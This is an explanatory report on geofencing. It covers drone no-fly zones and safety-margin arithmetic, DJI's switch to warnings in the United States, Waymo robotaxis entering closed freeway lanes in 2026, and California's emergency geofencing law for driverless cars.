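A satellite receiver reports latitude and longitude, while speeds and braking distances are in metres. Over a few kilometres, the software can convert one into the other with two multiplications, where the differences are in degrees:

north = 111,320 × difference in latitude

east = 111,320 × cos(latitude) × difference in longitude

At the latitude of Los Angeles, 34°, a degree of longitude is about 92 km and a degree of latitude about 111 km. Software that didn't multiply longitude differences by the cosine of the latitude would calculate an eastward distance of 10 km as 12 km.

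The software next runs the point-in-polygon test, but testing only the drone's current position is not enough. A drone that flies at 15 m/s and checks once a second moves 15 m between checks, so it could cross a narrow corner of a zone undetected. The software therefore draws a line from the drone's position to the point where it would stop if it began braking after the usual delay, and tests whether that line crosses any edge of the polygon. If the line enters the zone, or comes closer to it than the possible position error, the drone has to act immediately.

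Suppose the drone flies straight at a zone at 15 m/s. The system takes 1 s to react, the drone brakes at 3 m/s², which means leaning back by about 17°, and its position may be wrong by 5 m. The safety margin is:

15 × 1 + 15² / (2 × 3) + 5 = 15 + 37.5 + 5 = 57.5 m

A tailwind lengthens a drone's stopping distance because it adds to the drone's ground speed. It also weakens the braking, since the drone has to use part of its tilt to resist the wind.

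| Conditions | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s, still air | 7.5 m | 9.4 m | 5 m | 21.9 m |
| 15 m/s, still air | 15 m | 37.5 m | 5 m | 57.5 m |
| 15 m/s plus 5 m/s tailwind | 20 m | 66.7 m | 5 m | 91.7 m |
| Same tailwind, braking reduced to 2 m/s² | 20 m | 100 m | 5 m | 125 m |

Once it has stopped, the drone must stay tilted into the wind to hold its position. If the wind blows toward the zone faster than the drone's top airspeed, the drone drifts in whatever its software does.

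Drones also need a margin below an altitude limit. Many estimate their height from air pressure, which near sea level changes by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 m. If the weather raises the pressure by that much during a flight, the drone will be 8 m higher than it calculates. With the same delay and braking as before, a drone climbing at 5 m/s needs 5 m for the delay, 4.2 m for braking and 8 m for the pressure error, or 17.2 m in total. Under a ceiling of 120 m, it would have to react at about 103 m.

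An altitude error can also cause a horizontal one, because the floor of some airport zones rises with distance from the runway. If the floor rises 1 m for every 20 m of horizontal distance, an altitude error of 8 m moves the point where the drone enters the zone by 160 m, nearly three times the whole margin in the example.

Fixed-wing drones can't stop in mid-air, so they have to turn to avoid a boundary. The radius of a turn is v² / a, which is 75 m at 15 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². With equal accelerations, a drone flying straight at the boundary needs twice as much room to turn as to brake, but turning takes less room if the drone approaches at an angle below about 53° to the boundary. At 30°, for example, the drone gets 10 m closer while turning and 19 m closer while braking.

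A carelessly written point-in-polygon test can fail when the ray passes exactly through a corner. It may count two edges instead of one and place a drone outside a zone that it is in. NASA's PolyCARP is a library of polygon algorithms whose developers used a theorem prover to verify the core methods. Mia Stevens and Ella Atkins at the University of Michigan also worked on speed. Their method divides the polygon into triangles and starts with the one that contained the drone at the last check, so it rarely has to search the whole polygon.

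Proving that a geofence's polygon calculations are correct doesn't help if the autopilot fails. NASA's Safeguard is a separate device that predicts whether the drone is about to cross a boundary and can cut power to its motors. NASA has tested it in flight on small drones. The device has to act early because a drone keeps moving forward as it falls. From a height of 100 m at 15 m/s, a drone would travel about 68 m before hitting the ground, ignoring air resistance, compared with 37.5 m if it braked normally. Interference with satellite signals can also give even a correct program the wrong starting position.

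### Why DJI replaced the zones with warnings

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its own zones in the United States with FAA data. The former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app shows an alert but the pilot can keep flying. By law, pilots still need the FAA's permission to fly in controlled airspace.

DJI argued that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and that better tools had become available since 2013. One is Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, like a licence plate. DJI also said that the wait for an unlocking licence was unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. No regulator had asked it to keep the geofenced zones. The FAA told Hunterbrook Media that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". Fortune reported that a bill by Senator Chuck Schumer to make geofencing mandatory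 had stalled years earlier.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the change, arguing that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* also notes that many drones under 250 g don't have to use Remote ID. Even where Remote ID works, it helps the police find a pilot but doesn't stop the drone. Hunterbrook Media warned that hundreds of airports and other sensitive sites might now have to buy anti-drone equipment. The outlet has an investment affiliate, and its article names companies that sell such equipment, although it says the affiliate held no related positions at the time.

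DJI replied that GEO had always been a tool for education, not enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that, by default, its drones would not fly into or take off in sensitive places. DJI also said that similar changes in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk. Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones* reports that Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said users could disable the zones quite easily, so the zones would never have stopped a bad actor.

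Welsh is probably right about determined offenders, but a zone that an expert can switch off may still stop someone who has never heard of the restriction. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), an article for the US Forest Service, sorts pilots who fly near wildfires into criminal, careless and clueless.

DJI also pointed out in an interview that a Cessna doesn't limit where its pilot can fly, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025). But a Cessna pilot has a licence and sits in the aircraft, while a recreational drone pilot in the United States only has to pass a basic safety test.

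The complaint about delays is DJI's best argument, but it only supports faster unlocking. DJI could have kept the zones and opened them automatically for any pilot with LAANC approval, especially since it was already switching to FAA data. It would have had to build and maintain the link to LAANC at its own expense, with no regulator requiring it.

### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the change, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) describes the crash, based on the plea agreement. Peter Akemann launched the drone from the top floor of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the damage. He flew it at least 2,500 m towards the fire and lost sight of the drone. It struck the left wing of a Super Scooper, a plane that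 collects water from lakes or the sea, and left a hole about 3 by 6 inches. The two crew members landed safely, but the aircraft was out of service for several days.

Akemann pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. According to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025), the judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution. His lawyer said Akemann had wanted to see whether a friend's house had burned down.

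The FAA had banned drone flights near the fires with a temporary flight restriction, and DJI's system still had its no-fly zones. Akemann's lawyers said that he had relied on the drone's geofencing and that it had failed, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025). The restriction may never have reached the drone. DJI drones received new temporary restrictions only if they had an internet connection before the flight, according to DroneXL (2025). Robotaxi fleets face a similar problem getting updates to their vehicles when emergency services close an area at short notice.

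However, DroneXL was describing DJI's system in general. Neither the Justice Department's account nor the report on the sentencing mentions the drone's software, so it is unclear whether DJI had added this restriction to its data, whether Akemann's drone had downloaded it, or whether the drone had the zone in its data but failed to stop. The known facts show only that the restriction was in force and the geofencing did not keep the drone out. DJI's decision to remove the zones came after the collision, so it can't have been the cause.

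A case from Oregon shows another way pilots can misunderstand geofencing. Haub (2025), in *Sentencing Letter*, defended a man who flew a drone beside a federal building in Portland in September 2025, inside a restricted area with a one-mile radius. The man believed that his Chinese-made drone would not operate in restricted airspace. A defence lawyer has good reason to emphasise such a belief, and the letter doesn't name the manufacturer. Still, the mistake is understandable, because if a drone is supposed to refuse illegal flights, its owner may take a successful take-off as permission.

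### What applies in the United States now

American policy since the change has relied on legal restrictions, penalties and equipment to intercept drones. For the 2026 World Cup, the FAA closed the airspace within three nautical miles (5.6 km) of match venues, up to 3,000 feet. Pilots who broke the rules risked arrest, civil penalties of up to $75,000 and losing their drones, according to Mondaq's *FAA Declares 'No Drone Zones' For 2026 FIFA World Cup* (2026). *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions on Drones Indicate an Increased Focus* (Inman, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal agencies also moved in July 2026 to give state and local governments faster access to counter-drone technology.

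More permanent zones may follow. The FAA's *Designation-Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), a proposed rule published in May, sets out how operators of power plants, refineries, amusement parks, state prisons and similar sites could request a restriction. Congress originally told the FAA to set up such a process by January 2017. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says the standard restriction would typically cover the site itself up to 400 feet, and that the FAA expects more than 9,000 applications over five years. The agency later extended the public comment period, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026).

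These restrictions would add thousands of forbidden regions to the map but would not make any drone avoid them. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026) points out that they would not physically impede a drone or give the site's operator any power to interfere with one.

Under separate rules, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models for sale in December 2025, with possible exemptions. People may still fly the drones they own, and shops may still sell already approved models (Thubron, *The FCC just banned foreign-made drones from entering the US*). Many DJI drones will therefore stay in use for years, showing warnings where they once had no-fly zones.

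### Europe requires a warning

The European Union requires manufacturers to build geo-awareness into some drones. This function compares the drone's position with official zones and warns the pilot of a possible breach. Regulation 2019/945 applies the requirement to classes C1, C2 and C3, which cover drones up to 25 kg, and exempts class C0, which covers drones under 250 g.

A drone with geo-awareness may still enter a forbidden zone if the pilot ignores its alert. CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), the European standard for geo-awareness, sets minimum performance for detecting a potential breach and alerting the pilot. It treats geofencing, which would stop the drone, as optional. If a manufacturer includes geofencing, it has to work smoothly with the flight controls, since a drone that brakes or turns unexpectedly can also be dangerous.

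National authorities draw the zones, and DJI has gradually adopted their maps. DJI began in January 2024 with the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, and planned to reach the rest of the EU a year later. Since January 2026, its drones with a European class label have used only the official maps, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*. This eliminates conflicts between two maps, but the pilot still has to respond to the warning.

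A warning also has to come earlier than automatic braking because people react more slowly than software. If the pilot in the earlier example needs 3 s to notice the alert and pull back the stick, the reaction distance rises from 15 to 45 m and the margin from 57.5 to 87.5 m. If warnings come too early, however, a pilot who often flies legally near an airport will see many alerts that require no action and may stop reading them.

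Automatic prevention works even when the pilot is distracted, but it can block a legitimate flight if the map is wrong or the software has no record of the pilot's permission. A hobbyist would lose an afternoon, but the consequences could be much worse for a rescue team searching for a missing person. It is probably best to block flights by default around the most dangerous sites, give authorised pilots immediate access, and use warnings elsewhere. DJI's old system blocked flights around such sites by default but was too slow to give authorised pilots access.

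### Incursions before and after the change

If DJI's zones prevented many illegal flights, incursions should have risen after the change in January 2025. Avitt reports a rise over active wildfires in the United States, with 218 drone sightings in 2025 compared with 125 over seven earlier years combined. But 184 of the 218 came from the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles, which began on 7 January, six days before the change. NBC Los Angeles reported that incursions there were already well into double digits within the first few days.

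Excluding those two fires, there were 34 sightings in 2025, nearly double the earlier average of about 18 a year. But the numbers are small and depend on how many fires burn near cities. More people may also have owned drones, and the authorities looked harder for them. After the collision, a task force in Los Angeles used equipment that could detect a drone as soon as its owner switched it on, and made 49 detections and intercepts in a single day. Forest Service staff suspect that there are more incursions than are reported.

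Incursions also happened while the zones were in place. The Forest Service counted at least 20 unauthorised drone flights over or near wildfires in 2019, which stopped aerial firefighting nine times, according to Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire* (2025). These figures don't show how many flights the zones prevented, since they include only drones that took off.

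Not every drone changed on the same day, because owners had to connect the app to the internet and press "Update". Some drones probably kept the old zones for weeks or months. A useful study would compare incursions per flight by drones that had been updated and drones that had not, in the same places and weeks. DJI may be the only organisation with enough data to attempt this, but it gave no figures when it said the change in Europe had not increased the risk.

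## Robotaxis that entered closed freeway lanes in 2026

Between April and November 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, drove into closed freeway lanes or work zones at least 24 times. Waymo recalled its driving software twice over these entries, and California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Closed lanes are harder to look up than most restricted airspace, which has published coordinates that a drone pilot can check before take-off. Road crews put out cones and signs, often at night, move them as the work advances and clear them away before the morning traffic.

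### A boundary on the map and a boundary on the road

A robotaxi's operating scope, formally its operational design domain, is the set of places and conditions in which it may drive. Waymo draws up the area, and in California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve it. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, sent to another state regulator, reports that the DMV approved a larger area on 21 November 2025, adding San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state. The operating scope is a stay-in region within which the car plans its routes. Waymo can shrink it within hours by changing the maps or ruling out certain weather.

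A closed lane is a forbidden region inside the area where the car is meant to stay, but the car's stored map may still show it as an ordinary lane. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that these cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, and that a sudden change to the road creates a mismatch between the map and what the sensors detect. Unless someone has told Waymo about the closure, the car has to work out the boundary from cones, signs and parked vehicles.

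To stay out of a closed lane, the software has to detect each cone, recognise that the cones form a line and decide which side of it is closed. It also has to assume that the line continues beyond the last cone in view. Cones on a freeway may stand 30 m apart, about six car lengths, so a car can easily drive between them. At the start of a closure, the cones usually run diagonally across the lane, which makes the closed side fairly obvious. Further along, there is only a straight row with similar asphalt on both sides.

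The car also has to recognise the closure from a long way off. At 65 mph (29 m/s), with a reaction time of 1 s and gentle braking at 3 m/s², it needs this distance to stop:

29 × 1 + 29² / (2 × 3) = 169 m

At 40 mph, it needs only 71 m.

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that its engineers already expected difficulties there. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director, said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can differ from those on city streets.

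### Thirteen entries in April and May

Waymo described the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned freeway work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars better detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed the adjacent lane and entered lanes under active construction.

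Elliot Slade was a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a work zone in May. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he said the car sped up even though there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. The car failed first by entering the forbidden area and then by driving on as though it were outside it.

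Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. The recall didn't take the cars off the road. Waymo owns all of them, so it could install new software itself.

The report NHTSA received on 17 June described the planned software only in general terms, but the amended version of 2 July is more specific. The new software recognises work zones better, gives them more priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned work zones and to let remote staff give more help to a car that enters one.

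Accounts differ on when the cars returned to the freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says the return started in Phoenix on 29 July. In the amended report, Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. Waymo submitted that report on 2 July, almost four weeks before the Phoenix date, so 25 June is the best date for the first freeway driving after the recall. The later dates may refer to public rides, which could have started after an initial period without passengers. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 29 June, so the first cars returned before every car had the new software.

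### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Eight more Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which summarises Waymo's November filing, the cars did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. The eight probably include three cars that drove into a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A DMV spokesman said this happened on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

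The next day, a Waymo came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where patrol cars were holding back all the traffic behind them so that debris could be cleared from the road. Freedom Bunker reports that the Waymo drove past the stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars until several officers blocked its path. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

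A traffic break may be even harder to detect than a row of cones. No map shows it, and its boundary can move along the road with the police. The software has to recognise that a few patrol cars have closed the whole carriageway, including the gaps between them. It is unclear whether Waymo counted this incident among its eight entries.

On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its operating scope so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days, and on 11 November the DMV barred it from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways.

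| Date | Entries | What marked the closure | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Ramp closure signs | Restricted freeway driving while it improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Cones | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles | Narrowed the operating scope |
| 9 November | 3 | Cones | Added restrictions, then stopped driverless freeway trips |

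In a statement on 17 November, the DMV said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency also cited the corrective actions taken after the May incidents, which had not prevented the new ones. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but planned to keep testing with specialists behind the wheel.

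On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes and a separate one over cars that did not keep obeying an officer's hand signals. Each covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Every car had received an interim remedy for the closed lanes by 11 November, but Waymo was still working on the permanent one when it announced the recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

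### Recognising a closure and ranking it

In its June filing, Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The six Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp signs. For the seven Bay Area cars, Waymo listed both causes but did not state how many cars each affected.

The two failures can look identical from outside, but they need different repairs. Suppose a truck has stopped ahead and the planner compares the costs of two manoeuvres. The car can brake hard, which costs 60 because someone might hit it from behind, or it can swerve into the next lane, which may be closed. The cost of swerving is then:

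cost of swerving = probability that the lane is closed × cost of entering a closed lane

The numbers below are invented, and Waymo's planner is surely more complicated, but they show the difference.

| Case | Probability that the lane is closed | Cost of entering a closed lane | Cost of swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recognition | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | Enters |
| Good recognition | 0.9 | 200 | 180 | Brakes |
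| Perfect recognition, wrong ranking | 1.0 | 50 | 50 | Enters |

In the first case, the lane is closed but the software assigns this a low probability. Better sensors or more training on cones could solve the problem, as the second case shows. In the third case, the software assigns near-total probability to the lane being closed, but the car enters anyway because its designers set a lower penalty for entering a closed lane than for braking hard. Better perception would not change that decision. The engineers have to raise the penalty for entering, since the software is treating a hard zone as a soft one.

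In this example, the car stays out of the lane when the probability of a closure is above 60 / 200, or 30%. If the engineers raised the penalty for entering a closed lane from 200 to 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.6%, and a single cone that had fallen off a truck could make the car brake hard in fast traffic.

Entering a closed lane is sometimes the right decision. If another vehicle is coming straight at the car, an empty closed lane may be the safest place to go, though a worker could be standing behind a parked truck. The ranking therefore has to distinguish between hazards, since an imminent collision might justify entering a work zone but a slow vehicle ahead would not. Waymo didn't identify the "other freeway hazards" its cars were avoiding in its filing, so outsiders can't judge how bad the original ranking was or whether the new one is right.

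Tiền Phong's summary of the autumn entries mentions only failures to recognise closures. If that is the whole explanation, the June update may have corrected how the software ranks closures without making it recognise them reliably enough. But the same software does both, and when it is uncertain whether a lane is closed, it will also tend to rank the closure too low.

### Why narrowing the map was not enough

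The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = freeway trips × closures encountered per trip × chance of entering a closure

A narrower operating scope reduces the first two factors but leaves the third unchanged. A car that meets a closure within the area permitted by the new map is as likely to drive into it as before.

Waymo can exclude a closure from the map only if it knows about it. Road authorities can announce planned work, but a crew may start early, finish late or close a different lane, and a crash can close a road without notice. An unreported closure stays in the permitted area. Advance planning did not prevent the April entries in Phoenix, where all six cars drove into scheduled work zones.

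Waymo had three entries on one day within three days of narrowing the scope, compared with an average of 0.65 every three days before the change (eight entries in 37 days). The change therefore wasn't sufficient to prevent entries, but it may still have had an effect, because entries tend to come in groups. If the eight include the three cars at Burlingame, 18 of the year's 24 entries occurred on four days: 19 April, 18 May, 5 November and 9 November.

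Shared software is a likely reason for the groups. If one Waymo misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver may well read the cones correctly. After one car entered a closure, the operator could keep the others out by blocking that stretch of road on their maps. The operator would have to detect the first entry quickly, which is difficult if the car itself hasn't recognised the closure.

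Removing every freeway from the operating scope keeps the cars out of closed freeway lanes, but they also lose the use of all the open lanes. Engadget notes that losing access to freeways could significantly change the routes, length and cost of Waymo's rides.

### Flooded roads

An earlier recall also involved cars that entered a dangerous area, but in that case the filing shows that the car had detected the danger. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April, detected water that might be impossible to cross, and "proceeded at reduced speed". Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the road was in San Antonio, Texas, and that the flood swept the car away.

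Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle but not to deep water. Cameras and lasers detect the water's surface but often can't measure its depth, which may explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. But the car had detected enough signs of danger to justify stopping until a person could check.

Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day and later recalled 3,791 driving systems. It changed the maps and introduced weather restrictions to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was more likely. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

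Maps should help more with floods than with lane closures, because low-lying roads don't move and forecasts give some warning of heavy rain. But CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Some of those streets may have been slower roads, which the April restrictions did not target. The interim remedy also did not change how the cars respond to water, so they could still drive into any flood that the forecasts and maps missed.

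### Waymo's reply and the missing exposure figures

Waymo says it has received no reports of collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the November recall. It describes both November recalls as voluntary and as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Potter reports that the company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over its cars' driverless miles.

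None of the 11 entries led to a collision, but 11 is too few to show that entering a work zone is safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, 11 entries would still produce no collisions about 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because entries at the same closure are not independent.

The overall crash comparison is more substantial evidence, but it doesn't measure how well the cars recognise closed freeway lanes. A car can be much safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and still be worse at this. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and suspended them for part of 2026, so a total over all its driverless miles may reveal little about freeway work zones. Road workers on foot are most at risk there, and a single collision at freeway speed could kill several of them.

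The incident counts describe the right kind of event but don't include how often the cars encountered a closure. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, which would be one in ten if they met 110 closed lanes, but one in a thousand if they met 11,000.

Accounting for miles driven can reverse a trend in crash numbers. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

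The June software update is hard to judge for the same reason. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Between the two recalls, the recalled fleet grew by about 16%, and Waymo expanded its California service area in August. If the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the chance of entering a closure per mile could have fallen considerably, but if freeway driving barely increased, the update may have made little difference.

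Waymo could settle much of this by publishing how many closed lanes its cars encountered and how many they passed correctly, before and after each update. Comparing the cars with human drivers would be harder, because there is usually no record when a driver strays into a closed lane and gets out without crashing.

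## California's emergency geofencing law

A robotaxi that fails to recognise a closed street could still stay out of it if someone told the car's operator about the closure. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has allowed police officers, firefighters and dispatchers to send the operator an emergency geofencing message, which directs its driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. The legislature passed the law in 2024 as Assembly Bill 1777, and it is now section 38751 of the Vehicle Code.

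### From the fire to the fleet

Under section 38751, a fire department that wants to send messages to keep a company's robotaxis off a street during a fire must first notify the company (FindLaw, 2025). The company then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. An agency that gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August to send its first message.

Once the channel exists, almost anyone involved in the emergency response can use it, including the dispatchers, peace officers and first responders named in the law. The sender can use any common means of communication and identify the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or another customary method. The sender must also state how long the cars should stay away, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. If the emergency lasts longer than expected, an official can extend the time.

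The law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. Planned roadworks don't seem to qualify, so the law would probably not have helped with scheduled freeway lane closures.

When the message arrives, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It must also run a phone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. The remote operator who answers must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Every car needs a two-way voice device that reaches an operator just as quickly. Commercial trucks of 10,001 lb or more don't need the device, but the geofencing duty still applies to them.

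The DMV may not renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it meets the requirements for phone lines, voice devices and manual overrides, but this certification doesn't cover geofencing. New regulations in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* partly address this omission by adding the geofencing duty to what a company must certify when it applies for a driverless testing permit.

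### Two minutes to send an order

Under California's law, a company has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave an emergency area, but the cars have no deadline to obey. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* makes the common mistake of saying that the cars must leave within two minutes. The official summary of an earlier version of the bill, California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), is easy to misread this way because it puts "within 2 minutes" straight after the words about leaving the area.

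The DMV's first draft, proposed in April 2025, was closer to the popular reading. It would have prohibited driverless cars from operating in an "avoidance area" until the agency that sent the message authorised travel again (California DMV, 2025). According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed. The adopted rule follows the statute, so the company must issue direction within two minutes, and the area stays in force for the stated duration and any extension.

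The change weakened the rule in two ways. Under the draft, a car in the area would have been operating illegally even if the company had sent its order promptly. The draft also kept the area closed until officials reopened it, whereas under the adopted rule it reopens automatically unless an official extends the closure.

The California DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is stricter than the department's rule. It says that cars inside the zone must exit, that no others may enter, and that violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The department has a general power to restrict or suspend a testing permit when a company's cars pose an unreasonable risk. A company whose cars ignored the order could still have its permit restricted or suspended on that ground, but not for missing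 the two-minute deadline.

A federal bill would go further. Kevin Mullin, who represents parts of San Francisco and San Mateo County in Congress, announced it on 28 July 2026 with the support of San Francisco's mayor and fire chief (The Voice of San Francisco, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026) would require companies to comply with a geofence notice within two minutes, or follow a process set by the Secretary of Transportation. The two minutes would start when the official sends the notice, even if the company receives it later, and passing on the order would no longer be enough. The bill sensibly exempts cars that are leaving the area, since leaving a large area can take longer than two minutes. A notice could last up to 72 hours, with extensions, and could cover any "safety hazard", which might include roadworks.

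The difference between sending an order and clearing an area matters because the cars keep moving. At 25 mph, or 11.18 m/s, a car travels this far in two minutes:

11.18 × 120 = 1,341 m

A car 1.3 km from the fire can therefore arrive before the company has to send anything. A car 500 m away gets there in 45 seconds and could spend another 75 seconds among the fire engines before the company's deadline. The 1.3 km is the reaction distance in the formula for the safety margin, and braking at 3 m/s² adds only 21 m.

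| Speed | Distance in 30 seconds | Distance in 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 200 m | 800 m |
| 25 mph | 340 m | 1,340 m |
| 35 mph | 470 m | 1,880 m |
| 65 mph | 870 m | 3,490 m |

Cars that stop at traffic lights cover less ground than this, but many can still be within reach of the fire. On a grid of streets, the area within a 1.34 km drive of the fire is a diamond of 2 × 1.34², or 3.6 km². More than 1,500 Waymos stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. That is about 12 per square kilometre of the city, so about 43 would be close enough to reach the fire. Most would be heading elsewhere, but a single car can block a fire engine.

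A larger avoidance area doesn't help during those two minutes, because no car has received the order yet. The company could shorten the delay by forwarding messages automatically, but until the order arrives, each car has to recognise the emergency by itself. On 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect, a Waymo in San Francisco drove into a firework and caught fire, Gazetteer SF reports. The car was empty, and nobody was injured. Most fireworks burn out in less than two minutes, so a message about this one would probably have come too late.

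### An address is not an area

A message under section 38751 can consist of a street address and a duration, whereas an airspace restriction usually includes a radius and a ceiling. The law doesn't specify whether the fire department or the company decides how much of the neighbourhood to close.

If the burning building is in the middle of a 120 m block, the nearest intersections are 60 m away on either side. A circle with a 50 m radius covers most of the block but neither intersection, so robotaxis could still queue where the fire engines need to turn. A 100 m radius covers both intersections. A 300 m radius covers nine times as much ground, including streets that the firefighters don't need. If the message contains only the address, two companies could choose different circles and both claim to have followed it.

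The point can also be in the wrong place. Mapping software sometimes estimates where an address is from its house number, putting number 150 about halfway along a block that runs from 100 to 198. The address of a hospital or warehouse may lead to the front entrance when the fire is at the loading dock 200 m behind it. An intersection is easier to locate, but the same two streets can meet more than once.

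The company then has to turn the circle into a list of closed roads, because a robotaxi plans its route on a network of road segments. If the circle touches only the last few metres of a segment, the software has to close the whole segment or let cars drive up to the edge and turn around. A robot vacuum does similar rounding when it converts a drawn zone into blocked cells on its map, but a road segment can be a whole block long. Because the circle is flat, the list also includes any freeway that crosses above the fire on a viaduct, unless someone removes it.

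Officials could avoid much of this by sending the corners of a polygon, which the law permits since it accepts coordinates. But few dispatchers will have time to draw one while taking emergency calls. Cities and companies would probably do better to agree on default areas beforehand, such as the whole block and both intersections for a building fire. A dispatcher could then enlarge the area.

Some closures move, so any address or set of coordinates given for them would soon be out of date. The traffic break of 6 November, for example, moved along the freeway with the police.

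### What responders reported

Many of the best-known complaints came after the legislature passed the law but before it took effect. The power cut on 20 December 2025 began with a fire at an electrical substation and affected about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars had to be retrieved by hand at least 63 times, and that first responders moved at least two of them. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

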